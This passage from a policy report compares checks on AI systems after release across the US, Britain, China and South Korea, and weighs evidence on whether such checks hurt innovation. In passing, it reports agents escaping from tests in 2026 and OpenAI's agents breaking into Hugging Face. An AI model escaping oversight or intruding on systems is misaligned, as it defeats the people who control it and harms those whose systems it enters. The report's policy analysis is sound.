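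New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it has no track record yet.

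Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems of any size that help decide who gets a job, a loan or housing. Deployers would have had to review each system every year for discrimination and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they found any. Of the general state laws, it was the most like the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and what happened to it was similar too. Lawmakers first delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law that begins in January 2027.

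The new version relies mainly on telling people when an automated system is involved, explaining decisions that go against them and letting them ask for human review. These rights can help someone who suspects a mistake, but they are much less likely to reveal discrimination than the yearly reviews, which would have compared results across groups.

### Congress and the price of a national standard

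Industry and the White House have tried several times to limit such laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The administration also considered using federal funds to pressure states. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so these steps can work only if a court or Congress overrides the laws, or if states decide that the money matters more than keeping them.

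Outright preemption would have removed incident reports and audits without replacing them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require frontier developers to undergo independent audits twice a year. States could still regulate how people use AI.

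Which checks survive would depend on the line between development and use. Colorado's law would probably be safe, because a rule on how employers use hiring software looks like regulation of use. SB 53 is harder to place, because it puts duties on developers but requires them to report harm that may come from use. If a court treated that reporting requirement as regulation of development, the freeze could suspend it. Two audits a year would not fully make up for the lost reports, since developers may change a model many times between audits.

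In July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which includes incident reports. It would also require independent audits, risk-management plans and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Whether the bill covers a company would depend on how much it spends on AI research and development. The sponsors say the bill would avoid a patchwork of state rules.

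As written, this is the fullest federal proposal for checking frontier models after release. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late unless companies kept records as events happened and the people checking them were truly independent. The agents that escaped from tests in 2026 illustrate why such records matter, since an auditor who arrives months later can reconstruct an escape only from logs.

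A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems (S. 2938). In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, they argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A government programme would not depend on auditors paid by developers, but it would need to hire its own technical staff, as the EU's AI Office is still trying to do.

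Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that month that the House would not act on AI before its recess, which lasted until after the November election. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has become law. If they do not pass before the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, both will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

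## What have Britain, China and South Korea chosen?

Britain has no general AI safety law, and its government tests frontier models only when developers agree. China makes companies assess and register AI services that could influence public opinion. South Korea's broad AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government has suspended fines under the law for at least a year.

### Britain's tests by agreement

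Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests new types of AI model before and after release, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. It has no legal power to demand a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety.

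No law requires a new test after release. AISI can test the public version of a chatbot, as any customer can, but the developer doesn't have to announce updates or share its logs. AISI publishes some of its findings, but no rule specifies which ones.

AISI's early access proved fragile in September 2026. Anthropic left it out of pre-release tests for the first time, with Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep these models from AISI until US officials had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

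Britain announced on 12 October that it had kept its early access after all. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not promise that this would last. He said that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

In its 2024 manifesto, the governing Labour Party had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. According to Rough, the government has not introduced such a law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave it powers to make AI safety regulations, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them by October. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the government announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The team can act only on incidents it hears about, and developers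 have no general duty to report them.

### Britain's rules for medical devices

Britain requires checks after release for AI that counts as a medical device. Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers have had to track the safety and performance of devices already in use, according to *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025) by the MHRA, the medicines and devices regulator. The rules cover England, Scotland and Wales.

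A company that sells software to look for tumours on lung scans needs a surveillance plan in proportion to the device's risk. If the software misses a tumour and delays a patient's diagnosis, the company may have to report it. *Post market surveillance for medical devices*, by the law firm Cripps, gives an AI tool's missed abnormality as an example of a reportable incident. The company has two days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents.

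That example removes a doubt that weakens American reports, about whether a wrong answer from working software counts as a malfunction. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, which can reveal some gradual declines in performance. Both duties still depend on somebody noticing that the software was wrong.

The manufacturer does most of the checking, and the MHRA can order it to correct, suspend or recall a device. The MHRA publishes the safety notices that manufacturers send to customers, but the public doesn't automatically see the surveillance data behind them. A general chatbot with no medical purpose is outside these rules, even if patients ask it about their medicines.

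### Reynolds rejects compulsory testing

On 6 December 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing of frontier models before release should not become a legal duty. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared Britain might lose access to the models if it passed such a law. He also thought a British law would do little to restrain most frontier developers, because they are in the United States or China. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

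Losing access to new AI models could make Britain less safe. Attackers could use a new model to find flaws in hospital software, and British defenders would want the same model to find those flaws first. Constantin reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a regulator.

The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, made one of the strongest calls for testing. She urged developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before commercial release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she compared such testing to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. She also contrasted AISI's £80 million yearly budget with more than £2 trillion of worldwide spending on AI.

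Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally he is right, since Britain already regulates foreign cars, drugs and medical devices. But a company can choose not to sell there, and Byrne's committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based outside Britain's jurisdiction.

Reynolds's argument is weaker against duties that begin after release. The committee's list of gaps includes compulsory incident reports and a power to restrict or stop a model's use. A duty to report an incident within two weeks wouldn't delay a launch, and the largest developers must already prepare similar reports for the EU and California. A power to halt a model could make a company more reluctant to enter the British market, though Britain would presumably use that power rarely.

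*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, goes further and calls for an AI law and a new regulator. It objects that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If a hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice because of a fault in a rented model, for example, the hospital might be liable even though it couldn't inspect the model.

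The government has not ruled out legislation. In a September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) wrote that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four principles for global AI safety, reproduced in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). They include rapid incident reports and independent experts who can check whether developers are managing the risks. Business Quarter reports that Burnham wants to pursue the principles through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, while keeping the option of acting before the talks end. Britain supports both checks as international norms but doesn't yet require either for frontier models at home.

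### China's registration system

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to models that a company uses only for research or internal work. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this includes most public chatbots.

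A 2024 technical document, which later became the basis of a national standard, describes the assessment. The company or an outside assessor it hires builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It then asks the model at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Separate questions test whether the model refuses what it should without refusing too much else.

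This test is poor at detecting rare failures. A model that gave unacceptable answers to 50 out of 1,000 questions (5%) would pass comfortably. The first group of risks on the list is also political, including content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. Passing the test is therefore partly evidence of successful censorship, and weaker evidence that the chatbot gives patients safe advice.

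After launch, several events can lead to another check:

- After an important update to the model, the company should assess it again.
- If user numbers grow so much that the service changes significantly, or illegal content spreads in a way that suggests weak controls, the company must submit a new assessment within 30 working days. These triggers come from a 2018 rule on online services that can influence public opinion.
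- If the company discovers illegal output, it must stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.
- Officials can order an assessment or inspect the service, and can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms.

China's duty to report illegal output covers more than California's SB 53, which mostly concerns catastrophes. But Chinese law defines illegal content in broad and political terms, so a company may have to report a forbidden opinion, while a wrong drug dose may not clearly count as illegal content.

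The public can see which services have registered (346 by the end of March 2025) but not their test results, so outsiders can't tell whether a company barely passed or whether its model became less safe after an update.

Officials can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws allow fines. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against misuse of AI, including unregistered services and tools that digitally undress people. The CAC says that in the first phase officials acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal content. By these figures, officials enforce the rules on a large scale, unlike New York City with its hiring law. The figures don't cover how many harmful products remained or how many of the removals were political.

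China has continued to add duties. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with both visible marks and hidden data in files. An amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks and raises the maximum fine for the most serious failures to remove prohibited content to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

In December 2025 the CAC also proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. The draft required another security assessment when a service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. If a user spoke explicitly of suicide, a human had to take over the conversation and notify the user's guardian or emergency contact. This rule directly addresses the failure that Adam Raine's parents allege. It would also require companies to closely monitor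 very private conversations, in a country where the state can demand access to the data.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main safety duties apply to two kinds of AI.

The first is "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as healthcare, hiring, lending and energy. Its operators must manage risks, protect users, keep records and have people supervise the system. They must also be able to explain the system's results as far as is technically possible. A bank that uses AI to assess loans would need a plan for handling faults while customers are using the system, but the act doesn't prescribe a monthly test or a maximum error rate.

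The other kind is very large models. The rules cover those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations that also meet conditions on their technology and the seriousness of their effects. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks "throughout the AI life cycle", monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. When the law took effect, the ministry said no Korean model qualified. The act sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident, so the ministry might first learn about a serious failure from the news.

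Operators of high-impact systems must publish the main points of their safety plans, but not their test results. The ministry can investigate when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint, and it can order a company to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, for ignoring such an order, failing to give users a required notice about AI, or failing to appoint a local representative, which some large foreign companies must have. That sum is small for a large developer, so the order to stop is the more serious threat.

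The ministry promised that for at least the first year it would impose no fines and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. This gives small companies time to learn the rules, but nobody can judge from the first year how well enforcement works.

The early evidence is mostly about how prepared companies were. In a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups shortly before the law took effect, only 2% said they had a plan to comply. This suggests that the government had explained the rules badly or that start-ups didn't expect prompt enforcement, but such a small survey can't show what compliance costs or whether companies shelved products.

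### How the checks compare

| | What triggers a check after release | Who performs it | Are results public? | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: frontier models | AISI's choice; no legal trigger | AISI, with the developer's help if it agrees | Some | No power to order a correction |
| Britain: medical devices | Continuous surveillance; serious incidents; rising trends | Manufacturer, supervised by the MHRA | Safety notices, but not all data | Correction, suspension or recall |
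| China: public generative AI | Important updates; rapid growth; illegal output; official orders | Company or hired assessor; officials inspect | Register only | Correction, suspension or fines |
| South Korea: high-impact AI | Continuing risk management; complaints or suspected violations | Company; ministry investigates | Main points of safety plans | Order to stop or correct; small fines, now suspended |
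| South Korea: largest models | Continuing risk assessment; safety incidents | Developer, which reports to the ministry | No general duty to publish | Order to stop or correct; small fines, now suspended |

### Does a country lose out by acting alone?

Britain lost some of its early access in September 2026, although it had no frontier AI law for a company or the White House to object to. This supports Reynolds's point that Britain depends on other countries, but it also shows that avoiding legislation doesn't protect access. Not having a law may have helped Britain regain that access through talks, though nobody can know how those talks would have gone with one.

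China adopted binding rules early and still has a strong AI industry. Byrne's committee expects cheap Chinese open-weight models to speed up adoption around the world. But China's experience is a poor guide for Britain, because China has its own frontier developers and a huge home market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, but American security policy and Chinese internet controls make it hard to attribute their absence to China's AI safety rules.

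South Korea is a closer comparison, since it is smaller and many of its people use American models. OpenAI opened an office in Seoul in September 2025, nine months after parliament passed the AI Basic Act, so the prospect of a binding law did not deter the company. But the act is mild, its fines are suspended, and it doesn't require the independent pre-release tests that Reynolds rejected.

These cases contradict the broad claim that a country can't regulate AI alone without losing its industry or its access to foreign products. They can't settle Reynolds's narrower worry about compulsory testing before release, because neither China nor South Korea has required such testing of American frontier developers while depending on them as heavily as Britain does. None of the three cases shows a developer withdrawing a model because it had to report incidents after release.

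## Do checks after release hold back innovation?

Many objections to AI regulation concern rules that delay a launch. Checks after release seldom cause such delays, but they cost money, and a company may never release a product if it expects to lose money on it.

Suppose a company expects to earn €100,000 a month from a new hospital chatbot. If the law made it wait six months for approval, it would put off €600,000 of income while still paying its staff, and a competitor might reach the hospitals first. A duty to report serious incidents would cost it very little at launch. But if the company expected a profit of only €20,000 a year and thought monitoring would cost €30,000, it would drop the chatbot, so checks after release can also keep a product off the market, as a regulator's refusal would.

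The US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, treated these two kinds of rule differently in its testimony for a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026) objected to a bill that would require outside validation before anyone could sell or deploy an AI system, because the requirement could work like an approval system and cover low-risk products. But the testimony supported more openness about AI incidents, provided that companies get enough time to check the facts and judge how serious an incident was.

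### What a delay costs and what it buys

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) compared monthly stent prices and use at American and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. European regulators required evidence that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

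European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, compared with 11 for American doctors. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe 10 months earlier. Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% were never sold in the US, but these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Each extra month of trials cost a manufacturer about $1.6 million.

In return, American doctors had much better evidence. Researchers had published a trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313 patients. For stents sold only in Europe, the figure was 20%, with an average of 280 patients. European doctors benefited from the American trials too. While a stent was in a US trial, its use in Europe increased and became steadier. Stents outside these trials showed neither change.

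Grennan and Town then built a model to find the length of trial that would do the most good. The best policy required trials 16 or 17 months longer than Europe's, and the American rules were statistically indistinguishable from it. In the model, longer trials also made doctors more willing to use stents. The share of patients who received one rose from 24% under the European rules to 29% with 18 more months of trials. An influential 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman had found that stricter US drug testing rules did more harm than good, but it covered different products and an earlier period.

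Effective checks after release could speed innovation up. Doctors learned almost nothing from using stents after they went on sale, mainly because nobody systematically linked each stent to what happened to the patient. If they had learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the total benefit would have risen by 15% to 18%. Longer trials before sale would then have been unnecessary, and patients could have had new stents sooner. The top of that range is worth about $576 million a year in the US, though this is an upper limit because collecting good data always costs money.

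Rao and colleagues expect something similar for AI. They write that what developers learn from monitoring can improve their designs and earlier tests, "accelerating innovation and spurring further adoption". That is plausible, but they didn't measure it in their workshops.

The stent result applies only partly to AI. A chatbot's operator can record every conversation automatically, which makes it easier to learn after release. But the records rarely show whether a patient recovered, and the software may change before anyone studies it. The specialists who implant stents follow new research closely, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about their health. Grennan and Town warn that their results vary too much to apply to other products without care. They also couldn't study the effect of basic safety rules, because both regions had them, so their work doesn't support releasing AI without safety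 tests.

In their model, doubling the uncertainty about a new product's quality more than doubled the gain to patients from longer trials, while halving the uncertainty almost eliminated that gain. This suggests that testing matters most when a product's quality is uncertain, so a new kind of medical chatbot would deserve more testing than a program whose performance people already know well.

### What compliance costs

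Estimates of what the EU's AI Act will cost a company differ by a factor of about ten, mainly because they count different things. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission figure for systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules. DataGuidance, a legal information service, summarises a 2021 study for the Commission that estimated the cost for an average AI product. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association, gives the highest figures and attributes them to the Commission's analysis.

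| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| €23,850 to €40,400 per system | Extra cost for high-risk systems already under product-safety and quality-management rules | Mills |
| About €30,000 a year per product | Training data, records, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | DataGuidance |
| Up to €319,000 at first, then up to €150,000 a year | Compliance by a small or medium-sized company that develops a high-risk system | DIGITALEUROPE |

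Much of the dispute is about quality management systems, the written procedures a company follows to design, check and correct its products. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a disagreement between the Commission and Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Mueller counted the cost of such a system, which can be hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have one, and said that including it would be "misleading". Each side is right about some companies, since a maker of medical devices will have these procedures but a three-person start-up probably won't.

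Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, argued that a quality management system would cut an average smaller company's profits by 40%. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, so the system would cost about €400,000. Much of this seems to be a one-off setup cost. Spreading the €400,000 over five years would reduce the burden to 8% of profits a year, which is still heavy.

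The 2021 study also estimated that €30,000 was roughly 17% of what a company invests in an average AI product. The Center for Data Innovation forecast that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study, called the forecast factually incorrect. According to Tech Monitor, the forecast also predicted a 20% fall in European AI investment, and the Commission replied that the costs were largely overstated because most of the rules covered only high-risk systems.

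The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. If those applications attracted the same share of spending, the €30 billion would fall to between €1.5 billion and €4.5 billion. The Commission's total was lower still, at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. It had reason to expect little extra cost, since it considered most of the duties common practice among diligent companies. But it was also promoting its own proposal, so its figure deserves as much caution as the think tank's.

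None of these figures separates the cost of checks after release from other compliance costs. Most items in the €30,000 estimate are things a company must have in place before sale. DIGITALEUROPE's yearly figure is closer to a running cost, but it presumably also includes the upkeep of other compliance measures.

The European Commission estimates in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that reporting one cybersecurity incident takes 12 hours of staff time and costs about €440, excluding legal advice and software. Small and medium-sized companies put the full cost at €500 to €35,000. Companies pay this only after something has gone wrong, so even €35,000 should rarely determine whether they build a product.

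Monitoring adds costs, and how much depends on what the rule requires. The Commission based its estimate on a wage of about €36.50 an hour. At that wage, having a pharmacist spend a minute checking each of 200 chatbot answers a month would cost the hospital about €1,500 a year. If a rule required enough data to detect a doubling of a very rare failure, people might have to read 93,000 conversations per period. At a minute each, that would cost about €57,000. If a detector screened the conversations first and passed on 140, reading those would cost less than €100, though someone would also have to maintain the detector and check for failures it missed.

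Cost estimates also don't measure benefits. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's estimates of savings from the EU's recent reforms one-sided because the reforms could have other effects that outweigh the savings.

### Small companies and size thresholds

A company that earns €2 million a year would spend 7.5% of its revenue on an annual bill of €150,000, while one that earns €2 billion would spend less than 0.01%. Fixed costs can therefore protect the largest AI developers from new competitors. This objection applies to checks after release as well as before it, because a small company needs someone to run the monitoring even if it has few customers.

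Lawmakers can address concerns about innovation by giving small companies simpler duties. For example, the EU's Digital Omnibus offered small and medium-sized companies the simplified quality management that the AI Act had reserved for the very smallest, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. But if the full duties begin at a certain size, companies have a reason to stay below that size.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examines how labor rules affect innovation in France. A French company that reaches 50 employees must create a works council with its own budget, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Using patents to measure innovation, the paper finds that the share of innovative companies drops sharply just below that threshold.

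Those companies might have differed from others in ways unrelated to the law, so the researchers also looked at how companies responded when foreign demand for their products grew. Companies usually innovated more, but the increase was much smaller among those with just under 50 employees. They seem to have avoided growth that would have brought them under the rules.

Using a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which would lower yearly economic growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only minor inventions became less common. Companies that were going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to aim for an invention big enough to justify the cost.

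AI laws often use thresholds too, such as the $500 million in yearly revenue in California's SB 53. For a developer with that revenue and a 10% profit margin, a burden equal to the French one would cost about $1.3 million a year. Filing a few incident reports would cost far less, though frequent outside audits might come closer to that amount. The French study is therefore weak evidence against incident reports, but a good reason to make duties grow gradually with a company's size or number of users.

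Studies of other labour rules conflict. Aghion and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which companies innovated more after the government relaxed a similar size threshold. They also cite Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, who found more innovation in US states that gave workers stronger protection from dismissal. One explanation is that employees put more effort into new ideas when an employer can't use the threat of dismissal to keep most of the gains. That mechanism has no obvious equivalent in AI monitoring, so the US study mainly shows that regulation doesn't always reduce innovation.

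### Apps that disappeared after the EU's privacy law

The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their effect on products. The closest large study of a digital law is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how companies use people's personal data since May 2018.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and afterwards the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. Using a model, the researchers estimate that in the long run users lose 32% of the value they get from apps.

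Some of the apps that disappeared would have been useful. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers often can't predict which app will succeed, so a cost that discourages thousands of unpromising apps also prevents some successful ones. The same is probably true of small AI products.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect.

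The GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the researchers had few unaffected apps for comparison. In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns argue that without this comparison, the study probably overstates how many apps the law removed, and that other changes in the Play Store may explain the losses better. For example, if Google had cleared out old apps in the same months, the researchers could have mistaken those removals for an effect of the GDPR. Given the developers' own answers, the law probably had some effect, but the estimate of a third of all apps is probably too high.

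The GDPR also hurt developers by limiting the use of personal data for advertising, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their income had fallen. Checks after release mostly would not hurt AI companies in this way, because a company that has to monitor its product and report incidents can still sell it as before. The EU's exemption for older AI systems also makes a sudden mass withdrawal less likely. But the exemption ends when a company significantly changes a system's design, which could lead some companies to leave an outdated product alone instead of making the improvements that monitoring should encourage.

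### Duties without standards and rules that differ

Tomkowitz objected that several of the New York City bills would require businesses to meet standards that were undefined or left to later rules, so businesses could not judge what compliance would involve or cost. Suppose a law required companies to report "serious" chatbot errors without defining the word. If a chatbot gave the wrong dose and a pharmacist caught it before the patient took it, the company would have to choose between reporting an error that harmed no one and risking a fine.

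The European Commission accepted a version of this argument when it proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, warning that missing standards could slow innovation.

But waiting for complete standards also causes a problem, because people need data from real use to write them. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission admitted that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, partly because there were no mechanisms to monitor it. Technology also changes faster than standards. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who expect that standards written today will be inadequate within a year.

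It would be sensible to begin with duties that need little interpretation, such as reporting deaths and counting users, and add detailed ones later. The US crash order, for example, told carmakers which crashes to report without setting a maximum crash rate. A regulator needs a standard before it can fairly punish a company for letting accuracy fall too far.

Tomkowitz also warned that rules unique to New York City could conflict with state and federal ones and discourage investment, and questioned whether the city needed its own bills after the state's RAISE Act. When rules that apply before sale conflict, a company may have to test or even build its product differently for each place, which can be very expensive. Differences between reporting rules are easier to manage, but they still waste time. At 12 hours per report, reporting the same incident to four authorities would take a company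 48 hours and cost about €1,750. Industry representatives told the Commission that the staff who file these reports are often the people who should be dealing with the emergency.

One solution is to let companies report once and have the authorities share the report. The EU's digital reforms include a single portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents in this way. The European Commission estimates that 160,000 organisations would spend about €83 million a year, roughly €520 each, if they reported every incident, and assumes that the portal would halve this cost. The estimate is rough because it depends on a survey by Cloudflare, a company that sells security services. The Commission's calculation implies nearly 190,000 incidents, but an EU database recorded only 1,340 incident reports in 2024. Many of the unreported incidents were probably too minor to report, but the Commission says that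 companies report too few and hopes a simpler system will lead them to report more.

### Trade secrets and user data

A full account of a failure can reveal how a company built its product. If a developer reported that its chatbot gave wrong doses because of a particular collection of medical records, competitors would learn something about its training data. Rao and colleagues cite research that identifies trade secrets and the risk of lawsuits as reasons companies avoid openness. Reports can also expose users' data.

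These concerns apply much more to publication than to a confidential report. A regulator investigating the wrong doses needs to know what the chatbot said, how many people might have seen it and what the company has changed, but seldom needs the model's parameters or the patient's name. The public could get a shorter notice after the company has fixed the fault, so that attackers don't learn about a security hole while it is still open. But a regulator's database can leak, so it should hold no more personal data than the investigation requires.

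Tomkowitz's request for time to verify the facts is also reasonable, but reports could still arrive quickly if regulators accepted incomplete ones at first, as the EU's rules for high-risk AI allow. The first version might contain errors, but officials could warn other hospitals within days.

Requiring every competitor to report incidents would also reduce the disadvantage that honest companies face when reporting is voluntary. Some of that disadvantage would remain, so regulators would need to publish usage figures alongside incident counts and check companies that report suspiciously few incidents.

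### Do foreign rivals gain?

Some critics think Europe has already regulated AI too heavily. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes made by the Omnibus were "more cosmetic than real". European companies could fall behind foreign competitors if they have to spend money on compliance that those competitors can spend on research.

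A foreign company must follow the same rules when it sells in Europe, so the rules give it no direct advantage there. They may give it an indirect one, because an American start-up can grow at home first and pay for European compliance later, out of a much bigger income. A European start-up usually faces the rules from its first sale. Checks that become stricter as a product gains users would reduce this difference.

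In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford attributes Europe's shortage of large technology companies to its divided market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting skilled immigrants, rather than to regulation. The timing supports her view, since Amazon, Google and Facebook all started at least 14 years before the GDPR took effect. However, Europe already had an older privacy law when Google and Facebook began.

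Even if she is right that other causes matter more, regulation can still make the gap worse. The division she describes also consists partly of differing national rules, so badly coordinated regulation is one of her own causes. The European Commission now says that the accumulation of rules has sometimes harmed competitiveness, citing two 2024 reports by the former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta.

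The French labour study gives a sense of how much a rule can slow growth. If a rule cut growth from 1.7% to 1.6% a year, the economy would be about 3% smaller after 30 years. That is a serious loss, but far too small to explain why Europe has no equivalent of Google. A duty to report AI incidents would cost most companies much less than the French labour rules do, so it should affect Europe's position even less.

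### Are lawsuits and reputation enough?

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to monitor its products without being told to. The economist Steven Shavell made the case for relying on liability in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company usually knows more about its product than officials do, so it can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, and there are no lawsuits to pay for when nobody gets hurt.

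Shavell also explained that this approach fails when victims don't sue or when the harm is larger than the company could ever pay for. AI can cause both problems. Rejected job applicants and misinformed voters often don't know that software was to blame, and no start-up could compensate the victims of an attack on a country's hospitals.

Reputation works best when everyone can see the failure, as with the flattering version of ChatGPT, and less well when customers can't judge quality for themselves. In the stent study, longer trials helped patients but often cost manufacturers more than the extra profit they brought in. Grennan and Town suggest that this is why companies may test too little on their own. Their evidence is about tests before sale, but an AI company that pays for thorough monitoring has a similar problem, since many of the benefits go to patients and to other companies that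 use the same model.

Business groups don't always want more lawsuits either. Tomkowitz opposed giving people a new right to sue under the New York City bills, because it might encourage speculative cases and raise costs without making anyone safer. People could still sue under existing law, but it would be hard to rely on lawsuits as the main substitute for reports while also limiting them.

People who sue may also need the evidence that reports provide. Adam Raine's parents could describe months of his conversations with ChatGPT in their case against OpenAI, but a patient who took a wrong dose because of a fault in a rented model would have only one conversation to describe. The patient would need records of what had happened at other hospitals to prove that the developer already knew about the fault.

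## Why are these checks so often called anti-innovation?

Reporting an incident or rereading a sample of conversations doesn't delay a launch, yet critics often describe such duties in the same terms as rules that delay one. Much of this vocabulary comes from an older argument about whether inventors should need official permission. Money, lawsuits and competition may help explain why it spread, though the public record supports some of these explanations better than others.

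### From "permissionless innovation" to "simplification"

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default". He contrasts this with the "precautionary principle", which he describes as the belief that developers should have to prove an invention harmless before anyone may use it. He wrote the book, first published in 2014, at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

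Thierer mainly objects to requiring approval before sale. For example, he criticises the FDA for ordering 23andMe in 2013 to stop marketing health information from its $99 home DNA test. But he accepts that some harms need a remedy, and writes that "ex post measures", which come after the fact, are typically better. He lists lawsuits, contract law and the FTC's power to act against deceptive companies, and prefers disclosure rules to stricter ones.

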